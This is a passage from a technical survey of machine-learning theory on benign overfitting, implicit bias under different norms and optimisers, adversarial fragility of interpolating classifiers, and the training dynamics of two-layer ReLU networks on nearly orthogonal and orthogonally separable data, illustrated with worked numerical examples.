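Everything above relies on training that favours weights with a small Euclidean norm. Spreading the fit to the noise thinly over many coordinates adds little to this norm. Greedy methods such as boosting, which adjust one weight at a time, instead favour a small ℓ1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, tends towards a small maximum norm, the largest absolute value of any weight.

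*When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (Su, Li and Liu, 2026) calculates how much harm the ℓ1 norm does in linear regression. When the inputs are Gaussian with equal variances and the labels are pure noise of variance σ², boosting run to interpolation concentrates the noise in at most n coordinates. Its excess error falls only like σ²/log(d/n), whereas the Euclidean solution's falls like σ²n/d. Ignoring constants, these are about 9% and 0.001% of the noise variance for the n and d in the worked example.

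Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, showed that benign overfitting can fail completely when the ℓ1 norm is minimised. They used inputs whose coordinates are each plus or minus a constant, in a dimension that grows exponentially with n. With probability at least one fifth, the excess error of the minimum-ℓ1 solution is at least σ² log(n)/9, a bound that grows as data are added. The same method overfits benignly on Gaussian inputs with the same variances. In the two-valued case, the solution minimises the largest error on the training labels instead of the average squared error, and a few extreme labels can dominate the solution.

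These cases belong to the family of ℓp norms, where p = 1 gives the sum of absolute weights, p = 2 the Euclidean norm, and p = ∞ the largest absolute weight. Barzilai and Shamir prove that overfitting is benign for every p above 1 if the signal lies in a few strong coordinates and there are enough weak ones to absorb the noise. Ignoring logarithms, the number M of weak coordinates must far exceed n for p ≥ 2, n^1.5 for p = 1.5, and n^5.5 for p = 1.1. A large p has a different disadvantage, which is that the weak coordinates must have smaller variance. If each has variance s², then s²M must be much smaller than n for the Euclidean norm, while s²M² must be much smaller than n for the maximum norm. With n = 1,000 and a million weak coordinates, s² must be far below 0.001 for the Euclidean norm and far below 10⁻⁹ for the maximum norm.

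With Adam, the relevant norm can change during training. The algorithm divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small stability constant, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* points out that an earlier proof of a Euclidean bias relied on the constant being much larger than the estimate. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) describe how, with a small fixed constant, the classifier first nearly maximises the margin measured in the maximum norm and reaches a good Euclidean margin much later. This takes exponentially many steps if the step size shrinks like 1/t. The late change can improve or worsen the predictions. A theorem about Euclidean KKT points may therefore have little bearing on a network trained with Adam for a realistic time.

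### The cost: small chosen changes

The classifier in the worked example makes almost no errors on random new inputs, but someone who knows w can change its prediction with a very small shift. The shortest such shift is perpendicular to the decision boundary and has length ⟨w, x⟩/‖w‖. For a typical new input, this is 240,000/31,900, or about 7.5, which is 0.24% of the input's length of about 3,160. The shift changes each coordinate by about 0.002, while the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that used μ alone would need a shift of 3,000/54.8, or about 55. Random noise is harmless because hardly any of it points along w, but an attacker can put the entire shift in that direction.

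Most of this weakness would remain even if all labels were correct, since the required shift would then be about 9.3. The main cause is the noise ζ from the inputs, which 100 examples are far too few to average out. The classifier withstands smaller attacks. After the worst possible shift of length 3, the signal is still 4.5 standard deviations from zero, so the error is about three in a million.

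Label noise matters more in regression. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the minimum-norm solution in the setting of Bartlett and colleagues. If the label noise is not too small, the ordinary error tends to zero while the error under worst-case shifts of the input of any fixed length tends to infinity. An attacker can increase the squared error by the squared length of the shift times the squared norm of the fitted weights, and fitting the noise makes this norm grow without limit. Without label noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true ones, so their norm stays bounded. Under an additional condition, ridge regression, which penalises large weights, can't make both errors small at any penalty strength.

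A different attack works when d is fixed and the training inputs fill the space densely. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) prove that every interpolating method, however it is trained, is less robust in this setting than the best method that need not interpolate. The attacker moves a new input onto a nearby training example whose label is badly wrong, and more data puts more such examples within reach. Nearly orthogonal inputs are too far apart for this attack. In the worked example, any two inputs are about 4,500 apart, so the weakness lies in the direction of w rather than around individual wrong labels.

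In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that two-layer ReLU networks with constant terms have a similar weakness when trained on nearly orthogonal inputs of length √d. At every KKT point, there is a single vector along y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ, the same sum as in the worked example, that changes the prediction on every training example when subtracted from those labelled +1 and added to those labelled −1. If each class makes up a fixed share of the data, this vector's length is of order √(d/n), whatever the network's width. Yet there is a network that fits the same data and keeps its predictions on the training examples under every shift of length up to nearly √d/4. In the worked example, √(d/n) is 316 and √d/4 is about 790. The plain sum's predictions on the training examples change after shifts of 306 to 321 along w, close to √(d/n).

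A simple example shows why a large margin relative to the size of the weights does not make a network robust to small changes in its inputs. Suppose there are d examples, half in each class, each of length √d along its own coordinate axis. In the robust network, each neuron responds to one example, and a negative constant term keeps it inactive on all the others. A shift shorter than √d/2 cannot activate any other neuron. Removing the constant terms and halving the input weights gives the same outputs on the training set with a smaller norm, so maximising the margin selects this version over the robust one. But every example now lies at the threshold of all the other neurons. Moving an example slightly towards every example of the opposite class therefore activates half the network, and a shift of length about 2.8 is enough to change the predicted class, however large d is.

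Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random inputs with random labels, with d between 100 and 1,000 and up to d^1.5 examples, many more than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the examples ended up within 10% of the smallest margin, and a single shift much shorter than √d changed the predictions on all of these. Varying the width between 100 and 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

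The theorem covers training examples, but attacks on new inputs matter more in practice. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs for data from k clusters without label noise. The cluster means must be nearly orthogonal, but the individual examples need not be, so the number of examples n can be much larger than the dimension d. With enough examples to cover every cluster, a ReLU network at any KKT point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, yet one shift of order √(d/k) changes nearly all of these predictions. The shift depends only on the cluster means, so it works on any network that gradient flow may reach. A network that withstands shifts of √d/8 also exists for these data. It has one neuron per cluster, whereas the trained network responds to small movements along all k means at once.

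*Feature Averaging* (2024) attributes the fragility to this merging of many separate features into one direction. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that gradient flow finds a robust network on similar clustered data if a polynomial version of the ReLU replaces the usual one. Another remedy is adversarial training, which fits the labels under the worst allowed shift of each training input. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, showed that linear classifiers trained this way can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible error, with or without an attacker, if the shifts are moderate.

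## Does gradient descent lead a two-layer network to such a solution?

The theorems on KKT points describe the limit of training, which gradient flow approaches but never reaches in finite time. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained by ordinary gradient descent, with random starting weights and steps of finite size, overfits benignly after a finite number of steps.

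### The theorem and its assumptions

The data follow the cluster model. The noise has independent sub-Gaussian coordinates and is strongly log-concave, which means its density falls at least as fast as a Gaussian's in every direction. An adversary then flips each label with a probability that may depend on the input but is at most η on average. The adversary can therefore concentrate the wrong labels on particular inputs.

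The network can have any width m. Each output weight is set randomly to +1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed, while gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the input weights. The activation is a smoothed leaky ReLU whose slope rises from γ to 1. The theorem needs six assumptions, in which δ controls the probability of failure.

| Assumption | Requirement | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | n exceeds a multiple of log(1/δ) | Keeps the share of wrong labels in the sample close to η |
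| A2 | d exceeds a multiple of both n‖μ‖² and n² log(n/δ) | Makes the examples nearly orthogonal |
| A3 | ‖μ‖² exceeds a multiple of log(n/δ) | Puts every training input on its true class's side along μ |
| A4 | η is below a small constant | Lets the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones |
| A5 | The step size is at most of order 1/d² | Keeps each step from overshooting |
| A6 | The norm of all starting weights is at most about one step size | Lets the first step outweigh the random start |

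Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, enough steps bring the training loss below any chosen level, and the network fits every training label. Its error on new examples with noisy labels is then at most

η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)),

where the constant C does not depend on n, d or m. The first term comes from the wrong labels among the test examples, so the clean test error is at most the second term alone.

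No training method could guarantee a much smaller error. For Gaussian noise with equal variances and no wrong labels, Frei and colleagues cite a lower bound on the error by Giraud and Verzelen of the form c exp(−c′ min(‖μ‖², n‖μ‖⁴/d)), with constants c and c′. The term ‖μ‖² reflects the overlap of the two clusters, which limits accuracy even when μ is known. The term n‖μ‖⁴/d reflects the difficulty of estimating μ from n noisy examples. Since A2 makes d larger than n‖μ‖², the second term is smaller, and the upper and lower bounds have the same form.

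They agree only up to the constant in the exponent, and this constant matters in practice. In the worked example of the previous section, with n = 100, d = 10⁷ and ‖μ‖² = 3,000, the ratio n‖μ‖⁴/d is 90. If C were 100, the bound would be 81%, while the plain sum has an error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on the same data.

The constants behind A2 and A4 are also restrictive. For γ = 0.5, the proof requires a noise rate below about one in 100,000 and, for 100 examples and δ = 1%, about six trillion coordinates. The KKT argument allows a noise rate of about 12% for the same γ. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can overfit benignly at some positive noise rate, but gives little indication of how much noise would prevent this.

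Most later theorems keep A2 in some form. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks concerns data with far more dimensions than examples.

### Why wrong labels cannot dominate training

At every step, the influence of an example on the network depends on how well the network already fits it. For the logistic loss, the influence of example i is

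gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢf(xᵢ))).

This is close to 1 for a badly fitted example, 1/2 when the output is zero, and close to 0 when the margin is large. Wrongly labelled examples are harder to fit, so they might keep a large influence while the other examples lose theirs, and so dominate the network's training.

Near-orthogonality prevents this. One step of size α changes the margin of example k by approximately

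(α/n) · (sum over i of gᵢ ξᵢₖ ⟨yᵢxᵢ, yₖxₖ⟩).

The factor ξᵢₖ is the product of a neuron's slopes on the two inputs, averaged over all neurons, and lies between γ² and 1. The term with i = k contains the squared length of the example, about d, and outweighs all the other terms together unless the influences are extremely unequal. Each margin therefore grows roughly in proportion to the example's own influence. If two examples have margins of 2 and 5, their influences are 0.119 and 0.0067, so the smaller margin grows about 18 times as fast and the gap shrinks.

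Frei and colleagues use this feedback in a proof by induction over the steps, extending an argument Chatterji and Long made for linear classifiers. For each pair of examples, they track the ratio of exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) to exp(−yⱼf(xⱼ)). If gᵢ is more than 2C₁²/γ² times gⱼ, where the constant C₁ limits how much the squared lengths differ from d, the next step cannot raise this ratio. Otherwise, the ratio is still moderate, and one small step cannot raise it much. So the largest influence in the training set never exceeds 16C₁²/γ² times the smallest. This loss-ratio bound serves the same purpose during training as the nearly uniform average did for KKT points.

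### From balanced influence to correct predictions

The formula for the change in a margin also applies to a new input, but the sum then has no term for the input itself. The rest of the proof has four steps.

1. **The margin grows.** Averaged over new inputs, a correctly labelled training example contributes at least γ²‖μ‖²/2 in the right direction, and a wrongly labelled one at most 3‖μ‖²/2 in the wrong direction. Since the influences are balanced and wrong labels are rare, each step raises the average clean margin by at least αγ²‖μ‖²/8 times the average influence.
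2. **The weights grow slowly.** Each example pulls the weights with a gradient of length up to about √d. Because these gradients are nearly orthogonal, their average over n examples has a length of only about √(d/n). Each step therefore increases the norm of the weights by at most a constant times α√(d/n) times the average influence.
3. **The ratio stays large.** When we divide the margin by the norm, the step size and the average influence cancel. The normalised margin on new inputs is at least a constant times γ²‖μ‖²√(n/d), however long training lasts.
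4. **Few inputs stray from the average.** Moving an input by a distance r changes the network's output by at most r times the norm of the weights, ‖W‖. For strongly log-concave noise, such a function differs from its average by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−ct²/‖W‖²), where c is a constant. A wrong prediction requires a deviation as large as the average margin, and inserting the result of step 3 gives 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)).

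The proof also shows that the network fits every training label after the first step, and that the bound on the test error already holds then. Because the starting weights are tiny, all outputs are close to zero, so every gᵢ is about one half and every neuron has about the same slope on every example. The first step therefore moves each neuron's weights along y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ, the plain sum from the worked example. Further training only lowers the loss, and the loss-ratio bound ensures that it does not harm the predictions. The guaranteed decrease in loss is very slow. In the worked example, the theorem guarantees a loss below 0.005 only after about 10¹⁵ steps, ignoring constants.

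### Why the network does not behave like a fixed kernel

Earlier proofs for neural networks mostly relied on the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network with suitably scaled starting weights, each weight has to change only slightly for the network to fit the data, so the output is almost linear in these changes. Training then amounts to fitting a linear model whose features are the gradients of the output at the starting weights. These features are fixed, so the network cannot learn new ones from the data.

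The theorem of Frei and colleagues holds at any width, even for a single neuron. The weights do not stay near their starting values. The first step changes them by at least γ‖μ‖/C times their initial norm, and they later grow without limit.

The best classifier for two opposite clusters is linear, so the task remains linear even outside the kernel regime. The leaky activation is also fairly close to linear. Xu and Gu (2023), in *Benign overfitting of non-smooth neural networks beyond lazy training*, call this setting "semi-linear" because a change in a leaky neuron's input always causes a change of comparable size in its output. They extend the result to activations without this property, including the ordinary ReLU.

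### Neurons that switch off

With an ordinary ReLU, neuron j is inactive on example i if ⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩ is negative, and the example then adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. A neuron can help fit an example only if it is active on that example and its output weight has the same sign as the label. If no neuron meets both conditions, the network can get stuck without fitting the example. Practitioners call this the dying ReLU problem.

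If the network is wide enough, each training example is likely to start with at least one active neuron that has the right output sign. A random neuron has the right sign with probability 1/2 and is active on a given example with probability 1/2, so it fails at least one of these conditions with probability 3/4. All m neurons fail for the same example with probability (3/4)ᵐ, so the chance that this happens for any of n examples is at most n(3/4)ᵐ. With 1,000 examples and 40 neurons, this bound is about 1%. Xu and Gu therefore require m to exceed a multiple of log(n/δ), whereas the leaky network needed no minimum width.

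Training could still switch neurons off later. Xu and Gu prove that, on nearly orthogonal data, a neuron that is active on an example at the start stays active on it throughout training if the neuron's output weight has the same sign as the example's label. The example's own gradient increases ⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩, and the other examples overlap too little with xᵢ to reverse the increase.

New inputs need a separate argument because they contribute no gradient to keep neurons active. If we follow a neuron's response to a new input one step at a time, we have to allow at each step for the training example that most resembles the new input. This requires ‖μ‖² to be well above √d. Xu and Gu instead add up the changes in the weights over all of training, so the noise from different examples largely cancels and ‖μ‖² only has to be well above √(d/n). In the worked example, the two thresholds are about 3,200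 and 316, before constants and logarithms. Above the lower threshold, almost every new input activates all the neurons that match its true class and none of the others.

The resulting bound on the clean test error is exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)), essentially the same as for the leaky network. The coordinates of the noise no longer have to be independent. Xu and Gu don't specify the allowed noise rate, but their example value is at most about 0.1% for a ReLU. They also show that the training loss falls like 1/t after t steps, compared with 1/√t in the earlier proof.

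### Hinge loss: three outcomes

Under the logistic loss, every example keeps some influence throughout training. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is zero once an example's margin reaches 1, and the example then has no influence. The loss-ratio argument therefore fails, because when a correctly labelled example has reached zero loss and a wrongly labelled one has not, the ratio of the second's influence to the first's is infinite.

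*Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* (George, Murray and colleagues, 2023) bounds how often correctly and wrongly labelled examples update each neuron's weights. The correctly labelled examples are in the majority and share a direction, so they come close to zero loss first. To fit a wrongly labelled example, the network relies on what the paper calls carrier neurons, which have the output sign of the wrong label and stay active on that example from the start of training. Too many updates from correctly labelled examples could make all of its carrier neurons inactive on it, and most of the proof shows when this cannot happen.

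In their data, every input has length 1. A fixed direction v, which determines the true label, accounts for a share θ of the squared length, and the rest is random noise perpendicular to v. The table gives the range of θ for each outcome, without constants. The third column converts these ranges into the squared length of μ, using n and d from the worked example.

| Outcome | Signal share θ | Approximate ‖μ‖² for n = 100, d = 10⁷ |
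|---|---|---|
| Fits all labels, clean test error at least 1/8 | below 1/√(nd) | below 316 |
| Fits all labels, clean test error near zero | between √(log n/d) and 1/n | 6,800 to 100,000 |
| Fits only the correct labels, clean test error near zero | between 1/n and 1/(ηn) | above 100,000 |

The plain sum behaved similarly across these ranges. It predicted badly at a squared length of 300 and gave the mislabelled examples their true class at 200,000. The ReLU network, however, outputs exactly zero on such examples because they activate no neuron by the end of training. They therefore have no gradient, and their loss stays at 1.

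In the harmful case, the sign of ⟨v, x⟩ is the true label of every input for any θ above zero, so a perfect classifier exists, but gradient descent fails to find it. The proof uses the ReLU identity φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, which makes f(x) − f(−x) linear in x. If θ is very small, the memorised noise contributes more to this difference than the signal does, so its sign is often wrong. Whenever the sign is wrong, the network misclassifies x or −x. These two inputs are equally likely, so the test error is at least half the probability of a wrong sign.

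The theorems leave a gap between 316 and 6,800, which includes the worked example's value of 3,000. For the logistic loss, Xu and Gu's condition covers much of this gap, starting at about 1,400 with 100 neurons and δ = 1%, again ignoring constants. The hinge-loss guarantee is also weaker within its own range. Its error bound, exp(−cdθ²), corresponds to exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d). The exponent lacks the factor n, so the bound does not capture how additional examples help the network average out the noise.

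### What the trained weights look like

A bound on test error does not identify the solution that training reaches. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, study that solution for any nearly orthogonal training set with any labels. They measure how similar the neurons are by the stable rank of their weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank equals 1 if all the weight vectors are parallel and rises as they spread over more directions.

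In leaky ReLU networks, the stable rank tends to 1 for the neurons with positive output weights and for those with negative ones, as expected from the KKT analysis. Its distance from 1 shrinks like 1/log t. However, Kou and colleagues can show that the limit is a KKT point only if they assume that the direction of the weights converges.

In ReLU networks, the stable rank stays below a constant but need not fall to 1. It tends to about 2 in an example with exactly orthogonal inputs. In this example, each neuron with a positive output weight is initially active on a random half of the examples labelled +1 and memorises only those. Two such neurons share about a quarter of the examples labelled +1, which is half of what each has memorised, so the cosine between their weight vectors is about one half. For m vectors of equal length with these cosines, the stable rank is 2m/(m + 1), which is close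 to 2 when m is large. The neurons store different, overlapping parts of the training set, so the argument that gave the leaky network a flat decision boundary does not apply.

With both activations, all training examples end up with the same normalised margin, including those with wrong labels, and the loss falls like 1/t. It is still unknown whether some ReLU neurons keep switching on and off forever. Kou and colleagues checked the trends on ten synthetic examples with 784 coordinates, where the stable rank fell faster for larger values of γ. In networks with 1,000 neurons trained on MNIST, the stable rank fell quickly only when the starting weights were small.

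The squared loss, (f(x) − y)², makes the ReLU's effect on the final solution easier to isolate, because training can end at finite weights. With a single leaky ReLU neuron, gradient descent that reaches zero loss finds the minimum-norm solution. With a single ordinary ReLU neuron, a counterexample with three inputs in three dimensions shows that no such rule holds in general. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, prove that the rule nearly holds for networks of one or two neurons when the data are nearly orthogonal. The set of active examples soon stops changing, and the final weights lie at a distance of order √(n/tr(Σ)) from the minimum-norm solution, or about 0.003 in the worked example. But with labels of size 1, the minimum-norm solution has a length of the same order, so the relative difference need not shrink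 as d grows.

### Learning exactly orthogonal examples in groups

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole course of training for ReLU networks with exactly orthogonal inputs and the squared loss. Gradient flow trains both layers from near-zero weights, and the labels can be any nonzero numbers.

The loss falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. Each neuron can help fit only the examples that initially activate it and whose labels have the same sign as its output weight. During a plateau, all unused neurons are still tiny. Each quickly turns towards the sum of its unfitted examples, each multiplied by its label, and then grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the length of that sum. With labels of +1 and −1, neurons with more unfitted examples therefore grow faster. The first neuron to reach a noticeable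 size fits all its remaining examples at once, and the loss drops. The other neurons then turn towards the examples that are left but keep the size they have already gained, which affects which one reaches a noticeable size next.

Town and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the order and timing of these drops from the data and the starting weights, without training the network. When they trained six neurons on 64 orthogonal inputs, the drops occurred at the predicted times. The theorem is exact only in the limit as the starting weights go to zero.

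The solution with the smallest norm has two active neurons, one that fits all the positive labels and one that fits all the negative ones. Gradient flow finds it if, at the start, some neuron is active on every positive example and another on every negative one. Since each neuron is active on each input with probability one half, this typically requires a number of neurons exponential in n. With far fewer neurons, but still at least of order log n, each new neuron fits about half of the remaining labels of its sign, so nearly all examples are fitted after about log n drops in the loss.

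Using several neurons increases the norm of the parameters moderately. For labels of +1 and −1, a neuron that fits k examples adds √k to half the squared norm. If n₊ examples have positive labels and each neuron fits half of those that remain, the total for these labels is √(n₊/2) + √(n₊/4) + …, or about 2.4√n₊, whereas a single neuron would need √n₊. Town and colleagues prove an upper bound of five times the minimum, with a probability that tends to 1 as both classes grow. This probability may approach 1 slowly, because the bound on the failure probability decays exponentially in only the eighth root of the size of the smaller class, which is about 2.2 for 500 examples.

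This result covers only memorisation. Exactly orthogonal inputs cannot have the overlap that a shared class signal would create, and the theorem does not bound the error on new inputs.

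## What is orthogonal separability, and how does a ReLU network learn from it?

A dataset is orthogonally separable if any two examples with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a negative one. This gives the examples of a class something in common, unlike exactly orthogonal examples, which a network can therefore only memorise. Phuong and Lampert (2021) introduced the condition in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data* and identified the solution that a two-layer ReLU network reaches on such data. Their definition also allows an inner product of zero between examples with different labels, which several later papers exclude.

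### A condition on signs

The examples A = (3, 0) and B = (1, 1), with label +1, and C = (−2, 1), with label −1, are orthogonally separable. The inner product is positive for the pair with the same label (3 for A and B) and negative for the pairs with different labels (−6 for A and C, −1 for B and C). Each example can serve as a linear classifier for the whole set. For instance, ⟨B, x⟩ is positive for A and B and negative for C.

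Linear separability is a much weaker condition than orthogonal separability. The examples (1, 2) and (1, −2) with label +1 and (−1, 2) with label −1 are linearly separable, because the sign of the first coordinate gives the label. They are not orthogonally separable, because the two positive examples have an inner product of −3, and (1, 2) and (−1, 2), whose labels differ, have an inner product of 3. In general, the two conditions can be compared by multiplying each input by its label. Linear separability means that the resulting vectors all lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin, while orthogonal separability means that every two of them meet at less than 90°. In the plane, these vectors can therefore spread over almost 180° under linear separability, but over less than 90° under orthogonal separability.

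Near-orthogonality requires the inner products between examples to be small, whatever their labels. Orthogonal separability instead restricts only the signs of the inner products, according to whether the labels match. Any number of examples in the plane can therefore satisfy it, whereas nearly orthogonal examples cannot outnumber the dimensions. Orthogonally separable data can also include examples of very different lengths, and two copies of the same picture if they have the same label.

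Data can be nearly orthogonal without being orthogonally separable. The worked example with n = 100, d = 10⁷ and ‖μ‖² = 3,000 is nearly orthogonal, but even if all its labels were correct, noise would give about 17% of the pairs an inner product with the wrong sign. For all 4,950 pairs to have the right sign with high probability, ‖μ‖² must exceed about 2√(d log n), or 13,600. At ‖μ‖² = 20,000, the data satisfy both conditions.

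Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) point out in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* that a bias term can break orthogonal separability because it adds 1 to every inner product. The inner product of B and C then rises from −1 to 0, which Phuong and Lampert's definition allows but the stricter version does not. The effect is negligible for inputs with large norms. If we first multiply all three examples by 10, the inner product of B and C is −100 + 1 = −99. Raw pixel values are a worse problem because they are never negative, so the inner product of two images can't be negative either. Experimenters therefore subtract the average image first.

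### How each neuron finds a class

In these theorems, gradient flow trains both layers. The starting weights are balanced, meaning that the absolute value of each neuron's output weight aⱼ equals the length of its input weight vector wⱼ. Gradient flow preserves this balance because aⱼ² and ‖wⱼ‖² change at the same rate. The sign of aⱼ never changes, since aⱼ² can shrink at most exponentially and so never reaches zero.

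If the starting weights are very small, training has two phases. In the first, all outputs are close to zero, so every example has the same influence and the neurons do not affect one another. A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples on which it is active, which means towards the positive examples and away from the negative ones. A neuron with a negative output weight turns away from that sum. Small neurons turn as fast as large ones, because the input weights wⱼ change at a rate proportional to the output weight aⱼ, which is as small as wⱼ.

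Three sets of directions matter, and each is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of its members:

- The **positive cone** contains the weight vectors that are active on every positive example and on no negative one.
- The **negative cone** contains those that are active on every negative example and on no positive one.
- The **dead cone** contains those that are active on nothing.

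For the examples A, B and C, the table lists every direction wⱼ can have and how a neuron with a positive output weight moves from each one. Directions are measured anticlockwise from the first coordinate axis.

| Direction of wⱼ | Active on | Movement if aⱼ is positive |
|---|---|---|
| −45° to 63° (positive cone) | A, B | Towards A + B, at 14° |
| 63° to 90° | A, B, C | Towards 0°, until it is no longer active on C |
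| 90° to 135° | B, C | Towards 0°, until it becomes active on A |
| 135° to 243° (negative cone) | C | Away from C, which lies at 153° |
| 243° to 270° (dead cone) | nothing | None |
| 270° to 315° | A | Towards A, until it becomes active on B |

Such a neuron starting at 117° is active on B and C, so it turns towards B − C = (3, 0), at 0°. At 90° it becomes active on A, and at 63° it stops being active on C. It is then in the positive cone and continues towards 14°. A neuron that starts in the negative cone between 135° and 153° also reaches the positive cone, because it becomes active on B as it turns away from C. A neuron that starts between 153° and 243° turns the other way and ends in the dead cone.

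### Why a neuron cannot leave its cone

A neuron's response to training example k changes at the rate

aⱼ · (sum over active i of gᵢyᵢ⟨xᵢ, xₖ⟩),

where gᵢ > 0 is the influence of example i. On orthogonally separable data, yᵢ⟨xᵢ, xₖ⟩ has the same sign as yₖ for every i. If aⱼ is positive, every active example therefore raises the neuron's response to positive examples and lowers its response to negative ones. The neuron can become active on further positive examples but never loses one, and it can stop being active on negative examples but never regains one. In the positive cone, no change remains possible. In the dead cone the sum is empty, so the neuron stays as it is.

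This argument requires only that the influences be positive, so it holds throughout training, however unequal they become. All the terms have the same sign, so an example's own term doesn't have to outweigh the combined terms of the other examples, as it did on nearly orthogonal data.

Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, calculated how long the first phase takes. They measure how well the data are separated by a constant s, the smallest value of yᵢyⱼ times the cosine of the angle between xᵢ and xⱼ, over all pairs. For A, B and C it is 0.32. The set of examples on which a neuron is active can change at most n times. While the neuron is active on k examples, the next change comes within a time of order 1/(k√s). In the worst case, the neuron starts active on all the negative examples and becomes inactive on them one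 at a time, so the times between changes add up to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …)/√s, which is of order (log n)/√s. Becoming active on the positive examples one at a time takes about as long. These times assume that training minimises the loss summed over the examples. If it minimises the average loss, they are n times as long.

The bound excludes neurons that start exactly in the direction of the sum of the opposite class's examples (153° in the example), because they could take arbitrarily long to turn away. A randomly initialized neuron has probability zero of starting there.

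The proof requires the first phase to end while the weights are still tiny. Since the neurons grow exponentially, weights that start at scale ε stay tiny for a time of order log(1/(ε√m))/n. So ε can be at most of order n^(−n/√s)/√m. With 100 examples and s = 0.01, the factor n^(−n/√s) is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, far too small for a computer's usual number formats. Even with s = 1, the largest possible value, it is 10⁻²⁰⁰. Min and colleagues nevertheless observed both phases on images of two handwritten digits with starting weights of about 10⁻⁶, so the true requirement is probably much weaker.

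The network doesn't have to be wide. A neuron is certain to reach the positive cone if it has a positive output weight and starts out active on at least one positive example. With random starting weights, a neuron meets both conditions with probability at least 1/4. In a network of m neurons, the chance that either class ends up without a neuron is at most 2(3/4)ᵐ, regardless of the number of examples n. For 20 neurons, this is about 0.6%. On nearly orthogonal data, Xu and Gu's result requires the width to grow with log n, because every example, not just every class, needs a suitable neuron.

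### Each group becomes a linear classifier

The second phase begins once every neuron has reached its cone. The neurons in the positive cone are active on all positive examples and inactive on the negative ones, so together they act like a linear network on the positive examples. The reverse holds for the neurons in the negative cone. From then on, the two groups train independently, each on a single class.

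Phuong and Lampert could therefore apply known results about linear networks. The neurons in the positive cone all converge in direction to v₊, the shortest vector with ⟨v₊, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every positive example. Those in the negative cone converge to v₋, the corresponding vector for the negative examples. If we rescale the weights so that each class has a smallest margin of 1, the limit of training is

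f(x) = φ(⟨v₊, x⟩) − φ(⟨v₋, x⟩).

A network of any width thus ends up equivalent to one with two neurons.

In the example, v₊ is (0.5, 0.5), which gives B an output of exactly 1 and A an output of 1.5. At the end of the first phase, the positive neurons point at about 14°, close to the longer example A. In the second phase, B keeps more influence because its margin is smaller, so the neurons turn to 45°. For the negative class, v₋ is (−0.4, 0.2).

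The resulting classifier is not linear, although a linear one would fit the data. For the input (0, −1), both inner products are negative, so the output is zero and the network assigns no class. The linear maximum-margin classifier for the same three examples, w = (2/3, 1/3), classifies this input as negative. By contrast, leaky ReLU networks trained on nearly orthogonal data learn a linear decision boundary.

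Min and colleagues prove that the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t in the second phase and that the stable rank of the input weights is at most 2 in the limit. In a simulation, Phuong and Lampert trained 100 neurons on 500 orthogonally separable examples in 20 dimensions, far too many to be nearly orthogonal. They used stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small batches of examples, and started the weights at 5% of their usual size. The trained weight matrix had only two singular values noticeably above zero, and most neurons had a cosine above 0.9 with the predicted direction. The weight matrices of a four-layer network also had rank two, which no theorem had predicted.

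The end result doesn't depend on small starting weights. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, proved that balanced weights of any size lead to the same two directions, provided that for each class, at least one neuron with the matching output sign is initially active on one of that class's examples. They show that the total loss must eventually fall below the loss of a single example with output zero. The network then classifies every example correctly, and earlier theorems about late training, including that of Lyu and Li, establish convergence to the two directions. This argument gives no bound on how long it takes.

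Englert and Lazić also removed Phuong and Lampert's assumption that the examples with the smallest margin in each class span the whole input space. That assumption requires at least d examples per class, so it would have excluded all nearly orthogonal data.

For ReLU networks in general, a KKT point need not be the maximum-margin solution, but it is when the data are orthogonally separable. *The Convex Geometry of Backpropagation* (2021) matches the limit of training with a KKT point of a convex problem, and every such point is optimal. This holds because examples of the same class have positive inner products, so fitting them all with one direction requires no larger a weight norm than dividing them among several neurons.

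### The solution is known, but not its error

These theorems establish which solution training reaches, but they do not bound its error on new inputs. They also do not apply to benign overfitting, because a wrong label generally reverses the signs that the proofs depend on.

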